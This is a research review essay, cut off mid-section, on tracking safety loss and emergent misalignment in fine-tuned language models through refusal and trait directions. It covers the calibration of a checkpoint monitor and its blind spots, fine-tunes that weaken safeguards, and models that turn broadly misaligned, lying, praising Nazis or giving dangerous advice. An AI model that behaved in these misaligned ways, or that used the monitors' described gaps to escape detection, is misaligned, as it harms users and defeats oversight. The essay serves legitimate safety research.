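Controlled experiments use a few training recipes. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead compared 20 publicly available models with the four safety-trained models, of 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the same families. The refusal direction's rotation varied widely within a family. Among eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B, its cosine with the original direction ranged from 0.18 to 1.00.

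The cosine was only weakly related to how much worse a model had become overall. Across the 12 smallest models, the rank correlation between the two was −0.23, where −1 would mean that models with more rotation always deteriorated more. Across all 20 models, it was between −0.3 and 0.3.

That overall score, however, averages safety, refusal to help with cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability, and there is little reason for the refusal direction to track general ability. Han and Takahashi also publish safety scores for the 12 small models. Among the eight Llama models, those whose refusal direction had rotated most had generally lost the most safety. Ranking the eight by loss of safety alone gives a correlation of −0.83, or −0.77 without the pretrained model from before safety training.

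The four Qwen models show the opposite pattern, with a correlation of +0.80, though four models are too few for the number to mean much. The pattern reversed because the model with the most rotation, at a cosine of 0.71, had come to refuse more, as Mistral had. This model was trained to use tools. Its safety score had improved by 18 points, and its score for answering harmless requests had fallen by 30.

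A cosine near 1 can be misleading too. One version of Qwen3.5 27B, fine-tuned to weaken its safeguards, differs from the original only in layers 48 to 63. Han and Takahashi measured the cosine at layer 28, where the activations could not have changed, and got 1.00. For several other models, choosing a different layer or averaging over more tokens changed the cosine by about 0.5. That is larger than most of the differences in the table for Mistral and Llama, so cosines from studies with different procedures aren't comparable.

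In the Llama model with a cosine of 0.18, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a tenth of its original size. When two averages are nearly the same, small differences in the choice of prompts can determine the direction from one to the other. In such a case, a very low cosine is better evidence that the contrast has faded than that it has moved in a particular direction.

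### The most informative measurement

The projection of harmful requests onto the original direction has the best support of the four quantities. It fell as harmful compliance rose in Asif and Amiri's experiment, and two different penalties on changes to it preserved refusal.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), by Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, examined a medical version of Llama 2 7B that had lost some of its safety. At the layer they studied, harmful and harmless requests were less distinct than in the original model, and the layer added about a quarter less signal along the refusal direction. Almost all of this loss came from weaker inputs from earlier layers rather than from the layer's own weights. This is consistent with Han and Takahashi's finding that fine-tuning mostly changes weights perpendicular to the refusal direction,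 because the signal can fade without any training update aimed at it.

Chhabra and colleagues then edited the weights of the fine-tuned model so that a layer's output h became

h′ = h + α (d₀ · Πh) d₀

where Π keeps only the part of h in the subspace most active on harmful requests. This boosts the original refusal direction mainly when a request is harmful. Across five public fine-tunes of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 and six tests of each, the edit lowered harmful compliance in 24 of the 30 cases, left it unchanged in five and raised it in one. Refusal of ordinary requests changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The researchers adjusted the strength of the edit for each model, which probably helped. Even so, the fine-tuned models still responded to the old direction, so at least part of their problem was a weak signal along it.

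A monitor should follow harmful and harmless requests separately, though, and not just the gap between them. The gap along the original direction equals the magnitude multiplied by the cosine:

rₜ · d₀ = ‖rₜ‖ (dₜ · d₀)

For Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Llama models, this measure is about 2.77 for the original model, 2.17 after plain fine-tuning and 2.08 after training on refusal examples. By this measure, the model trained on refusal examples, which refused nearly everything, looks slightly worse than the plainly fine-tuned model, which carried out 38% of harmful requests. Measuring each group's position separately might have distinguished the two models, since refusing more of everything could have moved both groups up the scale. None of these studies reports that test.

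The projection can still fail when refusal moves to another mechanism, as it seems to have done in the refusal-trained Llama. Detecting this requires an ablation test, and finding out how the model now responds to harmful requests requires a behavioural test. The evidence that the projection gives early warning is also weak, because in Asif and Amiri's runs it fell at the same time as harmful compliance rose.

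## Can trait directions track emergent misalignment?

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. It is harder to track than refusal because it affects many traits and shows up in conversations unlike the training data. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor that reads seven trait directions, and it correctly classified 98% of checkpoints on datasets not used to calibrate it. But it rarely gave advance warning, and it failed completely on one larger model and on models that were misaligned from the start.

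### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a dataset that, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers containing security holes. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers gave no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models fine-tuned this way praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

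The original experiment had two controls. In one, the answers contained secure code. In the other, the code was just as insecure as in the main experiment, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational requests made a difference because they gave the assistant a non-malicious reason to write insecure code.

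Dubiński and colleagues later found that the educational control produced more misalignment than earlier tests had shown. When they worded the test questions like the educational requests, GPT-4.1 trained on that control gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. The rate stayed near zero for the version trained on secure code, and GPT-4o showed almost no effect.

The choice of questions also affects the misalignment rate measured in the main experiment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known rate, 20%, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

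Fine-tuning on insecure code doesn't affect all models equally. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on secure code and, separately, on insecure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, differed significantly between the two versions in both of their training runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise reports that alignment fell in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters.

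Training on bad advice causes misalignment more reliably. All 12 models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice. Part of the reason may be that the test questions also concern safety and harm, so the misbehaviour didn't have to generalise as far. This matters for the monitor because Nghiem and colleagues used small models, and most of their dangerous runs came from training on bad advice.

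### How the monitor works

The seven traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Nghiem and colleagues fixed these directions before fine-tuning, then used 115 neutral prompts to measure how far each model had moved along them every 10 steps. Their four main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

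They measured behaviour at the same checkpoints by asking 72 of Betley and colleagues' questions once each and having GPT-4o grade the answers. They left out code, refusals and incoherent text, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

With 72 answers, the boundary falls between four and five bad ones. For a model with a true rate of 6%, chance gives the measured rate a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, so labels near the boundary are noisy. The overall judgement of which runs ended up dangerous seems more reliable, since Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the final checkpoints' answers and agreed with GPT-4o on which of the 36 held-out runs these were.

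To calibrate the monitor, the researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA three times on each of four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless set that included some compliance with harmful requests. They tested the monitor on three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations.

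### One main axis of drift

In a principal component analysis of the 48 calibration runs, one combination of the seven readings explained 78.6% of their variance. As training moved the models along this axis, they mainly became less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking.

Overlap between trait directions could produce such an axis even if the models drifted at random. Suppose there are only two directions, with a cosine of 0.5. If drift is equally likely in every direction, the covariance matrix of the two readings is proportional to

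[1, 0.5; 0.5, 1]

Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, so the main axis explains 1.5 / 2 = 75% of the variance even though the drift had no preferred direction.

In one of three checks for this, Nghiem and colleagues replaced each run's drift with a random one of the same length and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. The main axis explained less than 54.5% of the variance in 95% of these repetitions, so overlap could account for a large part of the 78.6%, but not all of it.

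They also removed the overlap mathematically. If G is the matrix of dot products between the trait directions and Δ is the list of readings, the corrected readings are

Δ̃ = G^(−1/2) Δ

In the two-direction example, this correction would lower the main axis's share of the variance to 50%, as it should for random drift. In the real data, the main axis still explained 67% to 98% of the variance within each model, but only 57% when the models were pooled. The evidence that each model has a dominant axis is therefore stronger than the evidence that all four share one.

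The last check used the full activation space instead of trait directions. A single direction explained 37% to 78% of the variation in drift, depending on the model. If the drift were random, that share would rarely have exceeded 13% to 24%. The direction barely changed when any one calibration dataset was left out, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.989 to the original.

However, training Llama and Gemma on mathematics moved them in almost the same direction as training them on bad medical advice, though less far. It would therefore be wrong to call this direction the axis of misalignment.

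### Two runs with the same drift

Distance along the main axis isn't enough to tell dangerous runs from safe ones either. Two Llama runs moved along it by about 0.49 times the length of the original activation, but the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the one trained on subtly wrong advice 29.2%.

This is possible because the position on the main axis is a weighted sum of the seven readings:

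p = w₁Δ₁ + … + w₇Δ₇

Many different sets of readings have the same weighted sum. In a simplified case with two traits, harmlessness and helpfulness, and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, a model that loses 0.55 of harmlessness and 0.20 of helpfulness moves 0.33 + 0.16 = 0.49. A model that loses 0.15 of harmlessness and 0.50 of helpfulness also moves 0.09 + 0.40 = 0.49. The seven separate readings did differ between the two Llama runs.

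However, the monitor made exactly as many errors with three readings (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility) as with all seven. With honesty alone, it missed 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, although Nghiem and colleagues don't report how many false alarms it raised. The main axis may therefore do badly less because it is a single number than because the direction in which models move most is a poor guide to which of them are dangerous.

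The choice of traits still matters. When the monitor used harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking, it missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint. Traits also ranked very differently by usefulness from model to model, so the seven readings work better as coordinates used together than as separate measures of character.

### Accuracy on held-out data

For each model, Nghiem and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the misalignment rate from the seven readings. They applied it to 468 checkpoints from the held-out datasets. It missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged five safe ones. The table compares it with detectors that use other information.

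| Information the detector uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Main drift axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total distance the activation moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Seven main components of activation drift | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona vector was sensitive but produced many false alarms. Converting its readings into predictions differently cut the false alarms to 8.4% but missed 14.7% of dangerous checkpoints. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers read the persona vector on 20 prompts instead of 115.

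The choice of traits also contributed to the result. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

The held-out test was easier than it looks from the headline figures, because 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints came from training on number sequences, which never made these models dangerous and barely changed their activations. All five false alarms came from the other 95 safe checkpoints, a rate of 5.3% for that group. Those five checkpoints were from runs that later became dangerous, so the alarms were early warnings.

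Using a random forest also mattered. A linear model with the same seven readings missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 21.1% of safe ones. Tests on the calibration data alone had not clearly favoured the forest.

All the dangerous held-out runs involved bad advice, and the calibration data included bad medical advice. When the researchers removed the medical data from calibration and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

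A further test removed every kind of professional advice from the calibration data but added stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports. The monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs, compared with 68% without the sports stories. In the second case, Qwen and Gemma had no dangerous examples in their calibration data, and a random forest can't predict a rate higher than any in its training data. The monitor can generalise from one kind of bad data to another, but it needs examples of dangerous models to calibrate on.

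### Timing

In four of the 24 held-out runs that became dangerous, the monitor gave its first alarm before the misalignment rate crossed 6%. In 16, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the crossing, and in the other four it came later. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. The longest average lead was 10 steps, or one checkpoint, for Llama on risky financial advice.

The activations may still contain an earlier warning. The monitor estimates the current misalignment rate, so even a perfect version would raise the alarm only when the rate crossed the threshold. Researchers could look for early warning by training a detector to predict the rate 20 or 50 steps later, which Nghiem and colleagues did not do. Their monitor takes little compute and can be used to choose which checkpoints need a behavioural test.

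### When the calibration stops working

Harmless training can also cause a lot of drift. To test whether the monitor would misclassify this drift as misalignment, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt in the extreme-sports data. They then fine-tuned the models on either the reckless or the cautious stories.

The reckless stories raised the misalignment rate to between 7% and 26%, while the cautious ones left it below 1%. But in Llama, the cautious stories caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones. The monitor mostly distinguished the two, but it missed four of Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints.

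The table shows how the same monitor did when other conditions changed, without any recalibration.

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Extreme-sports stories | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| Reworded prompts for extracting the directions | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters | 0.0% | 7.4% |
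| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Model already misaligned at the start | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Full fine-tuning moved the models in much the same direction as LoRA but far faster. Drift along the main axis built up over about 60 steps with LoRA, but with full fine-tuning it levelled off by step 10, the first measurement after the start, so the distance a model had moved no longer showed how far its misalignment had progressed. Lowering the alarm threshold would have reduced the misses to 8.9%, but the researchers could pick the right threshold only because they already had the behavioural results.

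The two larger models gave opposite results even though the monitor's calibration data included a smaller Qwen and no Phi model. After recalibration on Qwen 14B itself, the monitor missed 16.4% of dangerous checkpoints and raised no false alarms.

Recalibration helped much less with models that were misaligned before fine-tuning. At low thresholds, the recalibrated monitor flagged every safe checkpoint. It did best with a threshold of about 22%, where it missed 21% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones. One likely reason is that the monitor measures movement from the starting model, so even a misaligned starting model gets a reading of zero.

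In a long run of 626 steps on Alpaca, a harmless set of instructions and answers, the models drifted so far that an alarm based only on the main axis wrongly flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues corrected this by adding the number of training steps as an input and calibrating the alarm on another long harmless run. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on financial advice and raised almost no false alarms on Alpaca. The extra readings had helped in short runs, but here a linear alarm that used all seven readings and the step count flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

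### What else predicts misalignment

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which questions a model would answer badly after fine-tuning, using only its activations on those questions before fine-tuning. They mainly studied two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. For each question, they measured how strongly the activation pointed along 150 reference directions, then fitted a linear model to predict the alignment score after fine-tuning. This linear model explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between questions, so some of that variation comes from how the original model represents the questions. Their method predicts which questions will show misalignment, while Nghiem and colleagues' monitor estimates how much misalignment there is.

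Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment usually grew as training loss fell. On 320 questions about harm, the correlation between loss and alignment scores was 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the score. Training loss did poorly in Nghiem and colleagues' comparison, but the two results need not conflict. Zhang and colleagues' correlations come from runs of one model on one dataset, where lower loss means that the model has learned more of the same bad advice. Across datasets, a low loss can also mean that a model has learned mathematics well.

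Even on one dataset, loss can be a poor indicator of misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein's models had learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-code task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became statistically detectable. In training on medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested how well trait directions can screen training data. They mixed harmful and harmless examples in equal parts and ranked them by their expected effect on an "evil" or sycophancy direction. Retraining the models without the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait, and retraining on only those examples increased it. Their most accurate method estimated how each example would change the weights. Simply projecting each example onto the direction was about 20 times faster and often worked nearly as well as standard methods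 for tracing behaviour to training data.

These rankings depend on the harmful examples looking harmful. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) caused misalignment with data that was appropriate in its own setting. For example, they trained models to select animals by sex for breeding and then asked them about fairness between men and women. The rate of misaligned answers on such questions rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%. The rate never exceeded 2% on Betley and colleagues' general questions.

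The internal directions were specific to each subject too. Bakman and colleagues extracted separate misalignment directions for gender, privacy and physical safety, and found that they were nearly perpendicular. They contrast this with earlier work on emergent misalignment, which found cosine similarities above 0.8 between directions from different datasets.

Both studies link the spread of misbehaviour to similarity between the training and test questions. Zhang and colleagues found that the more the activations of test questions overlapped with those of training questions, the more similarly they shifted during fine-tuning. Bakman and colleagues tested whether this similarity causes the spread by subtracting the test questions' average activation from the training questions' activations during fine-tuning, which made the two less alike. In most settings, this substantially reduced misalignment,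 although the models also learned the training data slightly less well.

If shifts spread this way, a monitor that averages over 115 neutral prompts could miss a change confined to one subject. A detector calibrated on general questions might also classify Bakman and colleagues' models as safe, which would be correct under the definition of danger it learned.

### Calibration and smooth change

Nghiem and colleagues' results are good evidence that position tracks behaviour when the model, the training method and the kind of danger resemble those in the calibration data. They are much weaker evidence that behaviour changes gradually, because a calibrated detector can also be accurate when behaviour changes suddenly.

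Suppose a reading rises from 1 to 5 over five checkpoints while the misalignment rate goes 0%, 0%, 0%, 30%, 30%. A random forest can learn that readings above 3 indicate misalignment and classify every checkpoint correctly. Someone watching only the reading would see it rise steadily, but could not know that 4 was dangerous without the behavioural results. Evidence of smooth change has to come from the shape of the trajectories, which depended on the training method. With measurements every 10 steps, the drift looked gradual with LoRA and like a jump with full fine-tuning.

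Calibration also requires someone to have produced dangerous models and recognised their behaviour as dangerous. This is feasible when a developer fine-tunes the same model many times and worries about known kinds of bad data. But Barak's argument is about successive generations of AI systems, which may differ in architecture, training and starting disposition. Two of the monitor's three worst failures came from changes in the model or its starting state. Developers could recalibrate the monitor for each generation, but they would first have to find that generation's misbehaviour through behavioural tests.

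## Does narrow fine-tuning use a disposition already present?

In some models, narrow fine-tuning does use a disposition already present, at least in part. Researchers have found directions that exist before fine-tuning and make a model broadly misaligned when added to its activations. In one experiment, keeping these directions out of the activations during training prevented emergent misalignment entirely. Not every training method uses these directions, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that it is still contested why training on bad code or bad advice does.

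### Two explanations

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) distinguishes two explanations for why narrow fine-tuning causes broad misbehaviour. On the inference account, the training data are evidence about who is writing. Competent answers that contain security holes or dangerous advice suggest a reckless or malicious author. The model uses the same representation of the author for every subject, so training that changes this representation changes all its answers. The persona selection model is a version of this account. On the accumulation account, training makes whatever changes help with the narrow task. Some of those changes also affect unrelated behaviour, and the broad misbehaviour is the sum of these side effects.

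The inference account more easily explains why, in the original experiment, fine-tuning on insecure code did much less harm when the users in the training examples said they needed the code for a class.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that even harmless falsehoods can cause misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to mathematics problems. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. They also taught the model false facts about recent events, using two kinds of training answers. Some came from a model told to assert the false fact, and others from a model given a coherent story in which it was true. The first kind caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts. Among models trained on the first kind, misalignment was highest where a probe showed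 the true fact still outweighing the false one (r = 0.96, excluding one outlier). A model that learns to assert what it represents as false is imitating a liar, which fits the inference account. But the two kinds of answers also differ in wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of belief.

Some evidence fits accumulation better. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, misalignment from insecure code appeared only after the models had nearly finished learning the task. If adopting a malicious persona were an easy way to write insecure code, the misalignment should have appeared early.

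### Persona features and shared directions

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-4o for representations of such personas. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations on pretraining text, then measured which of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They steered the model with 1,000 of these features and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

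Their explanation is that amplifying a character who gives bad advice lowers the training loss by making the bad training answers more probable, but also brings out the rest of the character's behaviour. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. These results compare finished models trained on different mixtures, so they don't show that the feature rises before misalignment within a single run.

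*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Features picked at random from those that had shifted most almost never had this effect. But among the selected features, the size of a feature's shift during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered the model, so the features that shift most are not necessarily the most useful to monitor.

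Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets share a direction. They computed it as the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, ablating this direction made many different misaligned models more aligned.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components in three versions of Qwen2.5 3B, one each trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They ranked attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, by how much each contributed to the misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in every version. When they replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with the original model's outputs, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance,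 41.7% to 11.1% for sports and 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. Replacing random heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect. The test used only nine prompts.

How closely the directions agree seems to depend on the kind of data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that, in two 32-billion-parameter models, directions from advice and chat datasets had high cosines with one another but low or negative cosines with directions from code datasets. Ablating a model's own misalignment direction reduced its misalignment, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code model increased it.

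### A subspace extracted before fine-tuning

A direction extracted from a misaligned model might be a product of the fine-tuning. Nadaf avoided this problem by extracting directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any misalignment training, using identical text on both sides of the contrast:

1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt.
2. It then reads that answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as carefully cautious.
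3. Nadaf averages the activations over the answer's tokens each time and subtracts one average from the other.

The answer's wording is the same, so the difference reflects what the prompt said about the writer. Nadaf collected these differences for medicine, finance, sport and code, and took the four main directions in each domain.

The average overlap between domains was 0.51, where 1 means identical subspaces and 0 means perpendicular ones. Random subspaces would overlap by only 0.0008, but exceeding that is weak evidence that Nadaf found something specific, since the same method gave 0.46 for prompts about different topics and 0.80 for prompts about writing style. Stronger evidence is that the subspace common to the four domains overlapped little with the corresponding ones for style (0.18) and topic (0.10).

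The directions exist before the fine-tuning that causes misalignment, but they come from a model that had already been post-trained. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a related direction already readable in a Qwen2.5 base model. This agrees with the evidence that directions for traits such as evil form during pretraining.

### Removing the subspace

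Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice with LoRA. During training, Nadaf ablated the subspace, which has up to four dimensions per layer, from the model's activations at three layers. Nadaf turned the ablation off before testing, to measure what the weights had learned without the subspace. The table compares this method with two other ways of removing the subspace.

| What Nadaf removed the subspace from | Misaligned answers | Without removal | With a random subspace removed |
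|---|---|---|---|
| Activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Weight updates during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% | – |
| Activations of the fine-tuned model as it answers | 17.7% | 27.9% | 28.2% |

The first result held when Nadaf trained for a second epoch, switched to extreme-sports advice, or removed only the part of the subspace perpendicular to the model's Assistant direction. The last row shows that the subspace mattered more while misalignment was forming than afterwards. Removing it from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers.

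Ablating the subspace during fine-tuning also prevented the behaviour that the training was meant to teach. The model gave reckless financial advice 90% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, but never after fine-tuning with the ablation. Nadaf measured the reckless advice and the broad misbehaviour with the same alignment score, so anything that improves the score in general will lower the measured rate of both. The ablation may have removed a misaligned disposition, or the model's ability to take on any bad character.

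The model may also have learned to give reckless advice only when the subspace is missing, and stopped because the ablation was turned off before the test. Testing the model with the ablation still on would help check this.

The random subspace was also a weak control. It had the same number of dimensions, but activations vary much less along random directions, so removing it disturbed the model less. These results come from one researcher's work on one model.

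Even if the result holds up, it fits both the inference and accumulation accounts. Nadaf counts it in favour of inference, but under the accumulation account the narrow task also uses directions that affect other behaviour, so removing them should prevent the side effects too.

### Adding the subspace

Nadaf also added the main direction of the subspace to the original model's activations, without fine-tuning. The strength of this addition is given as a percentage of the typical length of an activation.

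| Strength | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% | 19.8% | 45.4% |
| Average alignment score (0 to 100) | 94.0 | 90.9 | 79.9 | 61.5 | 38.8 |

At least 98% of answers were coherent at each of these strengths, and a random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers. At 30%, the model was more misaligned than the one fine-tuned on financial advice. Because no training took place, this is the clearest evidence that the original model could already misbehave broadly, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning produces misbehaviour in the same way.

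### The first step of training

To test how early the link to misalignment appears, Nadaf compared the probabilities of two prepared answers to each of a set of unrelated prompts:

m = log P(misaligned answer) − log P(aligned answer)

A rise in this margin means the model has shifted toward the misaligned answer. Nadaf calculated how the first optimiser step would change the margin, then fine-tuned the model and measured the change. Across groups of prompts, the calculated and measured changes correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 at every checkpoint from step 20 to step 375.

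This predicts which prompts training will affect, but it doesn't predict which datasets will cause misalignment. The first training step on insecure code predicted the changes from training on the educational version nearly as well as those from training on insecure code. It raised the margin more than the first step on the educational version did in 69% of prompt groups, as the inference account predicts, but the difference was only about 7% of the shared effect. A first step on ordinary, harmless chat raised the margin more than either.

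Training on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and training on the educational version gave 4.5% to 8.0%, so the models' answers don't support the distinction between the two datasets.

Nadaf also tested the two accounts by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. On the inference account, this should make misalignment worse, because an author who is reckless about four subjects is probably reckless in general. Spreading the data raised the log probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than adding together the weight changes from four single-subject models. When Nadaf also counted the aligned answers, the effect reversed, to −9.2. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.9%, compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

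### Editing the weights afterwards

If the disposition were a separate addition to the weights, we should be able to remove it after training. Nadaf tried three edits, and none worked. One edit subtracted the persona component from the fine-tuned weights, but this did almost nothing because that component made up only 0.3% of the total change.

In another test, Nadaf edited the weights so that several layers could no longer write to the subspace, then added the direction back to the activations. The margin began to shift toward misaligned answers at the same steering strength as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it overlapped with the original. The disposition could therefore return even though the edit was meant to clear its directions. All three edits translate activation directions into weight changes in a similar way, so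 a different method might still work. Nadaf judged the edits by the margin and did not grade any answers.

### Fine-tuning as steering

Beckmann and Butlin offer a simple explanation of how changing weights can turn up a direction in the activations. A LoRA update adds BAx to a layer's output. In the simplest case, B is a single column b and A a single row a, so

BAx = (a · x) b

The added vector always lies along b, and only its size depends on the input x. If a · x is about the same for every token, the update adds nearly the same vector each time. If that vector is also a multiple of a persona vector, the update is nearly equivalent to steering with that persona vector.

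Beckmann and Butlin argue that training on insecure code can't plausibly teach a model new malicious answers about politics or dinner guests. In their view, the model must already have been able to produce these answers, and moving along the persona vector makes them accessible.

LoRA sometimes learns to add an almost constant vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the risky option, without telling it the pattern. The model could then describe itself as risk-seeking. The vectors that a single-layer LoRA added on a training example and on a passage about the battle of Trafalgar nearly all lay along the same line. Replacing the LoRA with a constant vector preserved some of the generalisation.

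*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that trained steering vectors usually matched full fine-tuning on mathematics. Where they fell short, LoRA usually closed the gap, so a constant vector isn't always enough. These tasks didn't involve emergent misalignment.

The vector also doesn't have to lie along the known trait direction. When Wang and colleagues trained steering vectors directly for one of their tasks, different random seeds gave vectors with low cosine similarity. This might explain why misalignment didn't fall when Nadaf blocked weight updates along the persona subspace. Training may add some other vector, which later layers turn into movement along the subspace. A monitor would then have to read the activations, because the weight changes could look unrelated to the trait.

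### When fine-tuning takes another route

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code and found that whether the activations moved toward the misaligned persona direction depended on the training method. With LoRA, they did, and 3.4% of answers were misaligned. With full fine-tuning on the same data, they moved away from it, and 0.3% of answers were misaligned. Misalignment also fell as the rank of the LoRA update rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64.

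One proposed explanation is that the persona is a shortcut. On this account, a small update can't build a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code, so it relies on a character who would write it, while a larger update can build the mechanism directly. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice also produced about 22% misaligned answers, so the shortcut isn't limited to small updates.

Interfering with the direction during training can also increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. Nadaf's ablation sets the component to zero, whereas steering away can push it below zero, a shift that training can compensate for.

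### A known route, and possibly a short one

If fine-tuning draws on directions that already exist, researchers can extract them in advance without a misaligned model, which they do need to calibrate Nghiem and colleagues' monitor. They would still need to learn how far a model can move along them before its behaviour changes, and Nadaf did not track the model's position across checkpoints.

Screening data before fine-tuning does not always predict its effect. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues projected two kinds of false-fact data onto eight persona vectors and got similar results for both, although one kind caused more misalignment.

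A disposition that is ready to use may also need little training to appear. In Nadaf's run on insecure code, the margin had completed about 95% of its total rise by step 20 of 375, though it rose almost as fast on the educational version. OpenAI's researchers also needed only about 120 examples of secure code to realign a misaligned GPT-4o. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly fast realignment in its own experiments, but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training answers.

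Misaligned answers also appeared early in Nadaf's main experiment. Their rate was already 30.0% at the first measurement, a quarter of the way through training on financial advice, and it was 27.7% at the end. Because the rise came before the first measurement, these measurements can't show how gradual it was.

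## Can behaviour jump while internal measures move gradually?

Behaviour can jump while a projection rises steadily if, near some threshold, a small change in the projection causes a large change in behaviour. Steering experiments show that some traits respond this way. There is less evidence from training, because few studies measure both activations and behaviour often enough during the same run. Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score answers.

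### A behaviour with a threshold

Suppose a model's projection on a trait direction, s, rises evenly from 0 to 10 over 100 training steps, and the chance that an answer shows the trait is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−3(s − 6)))

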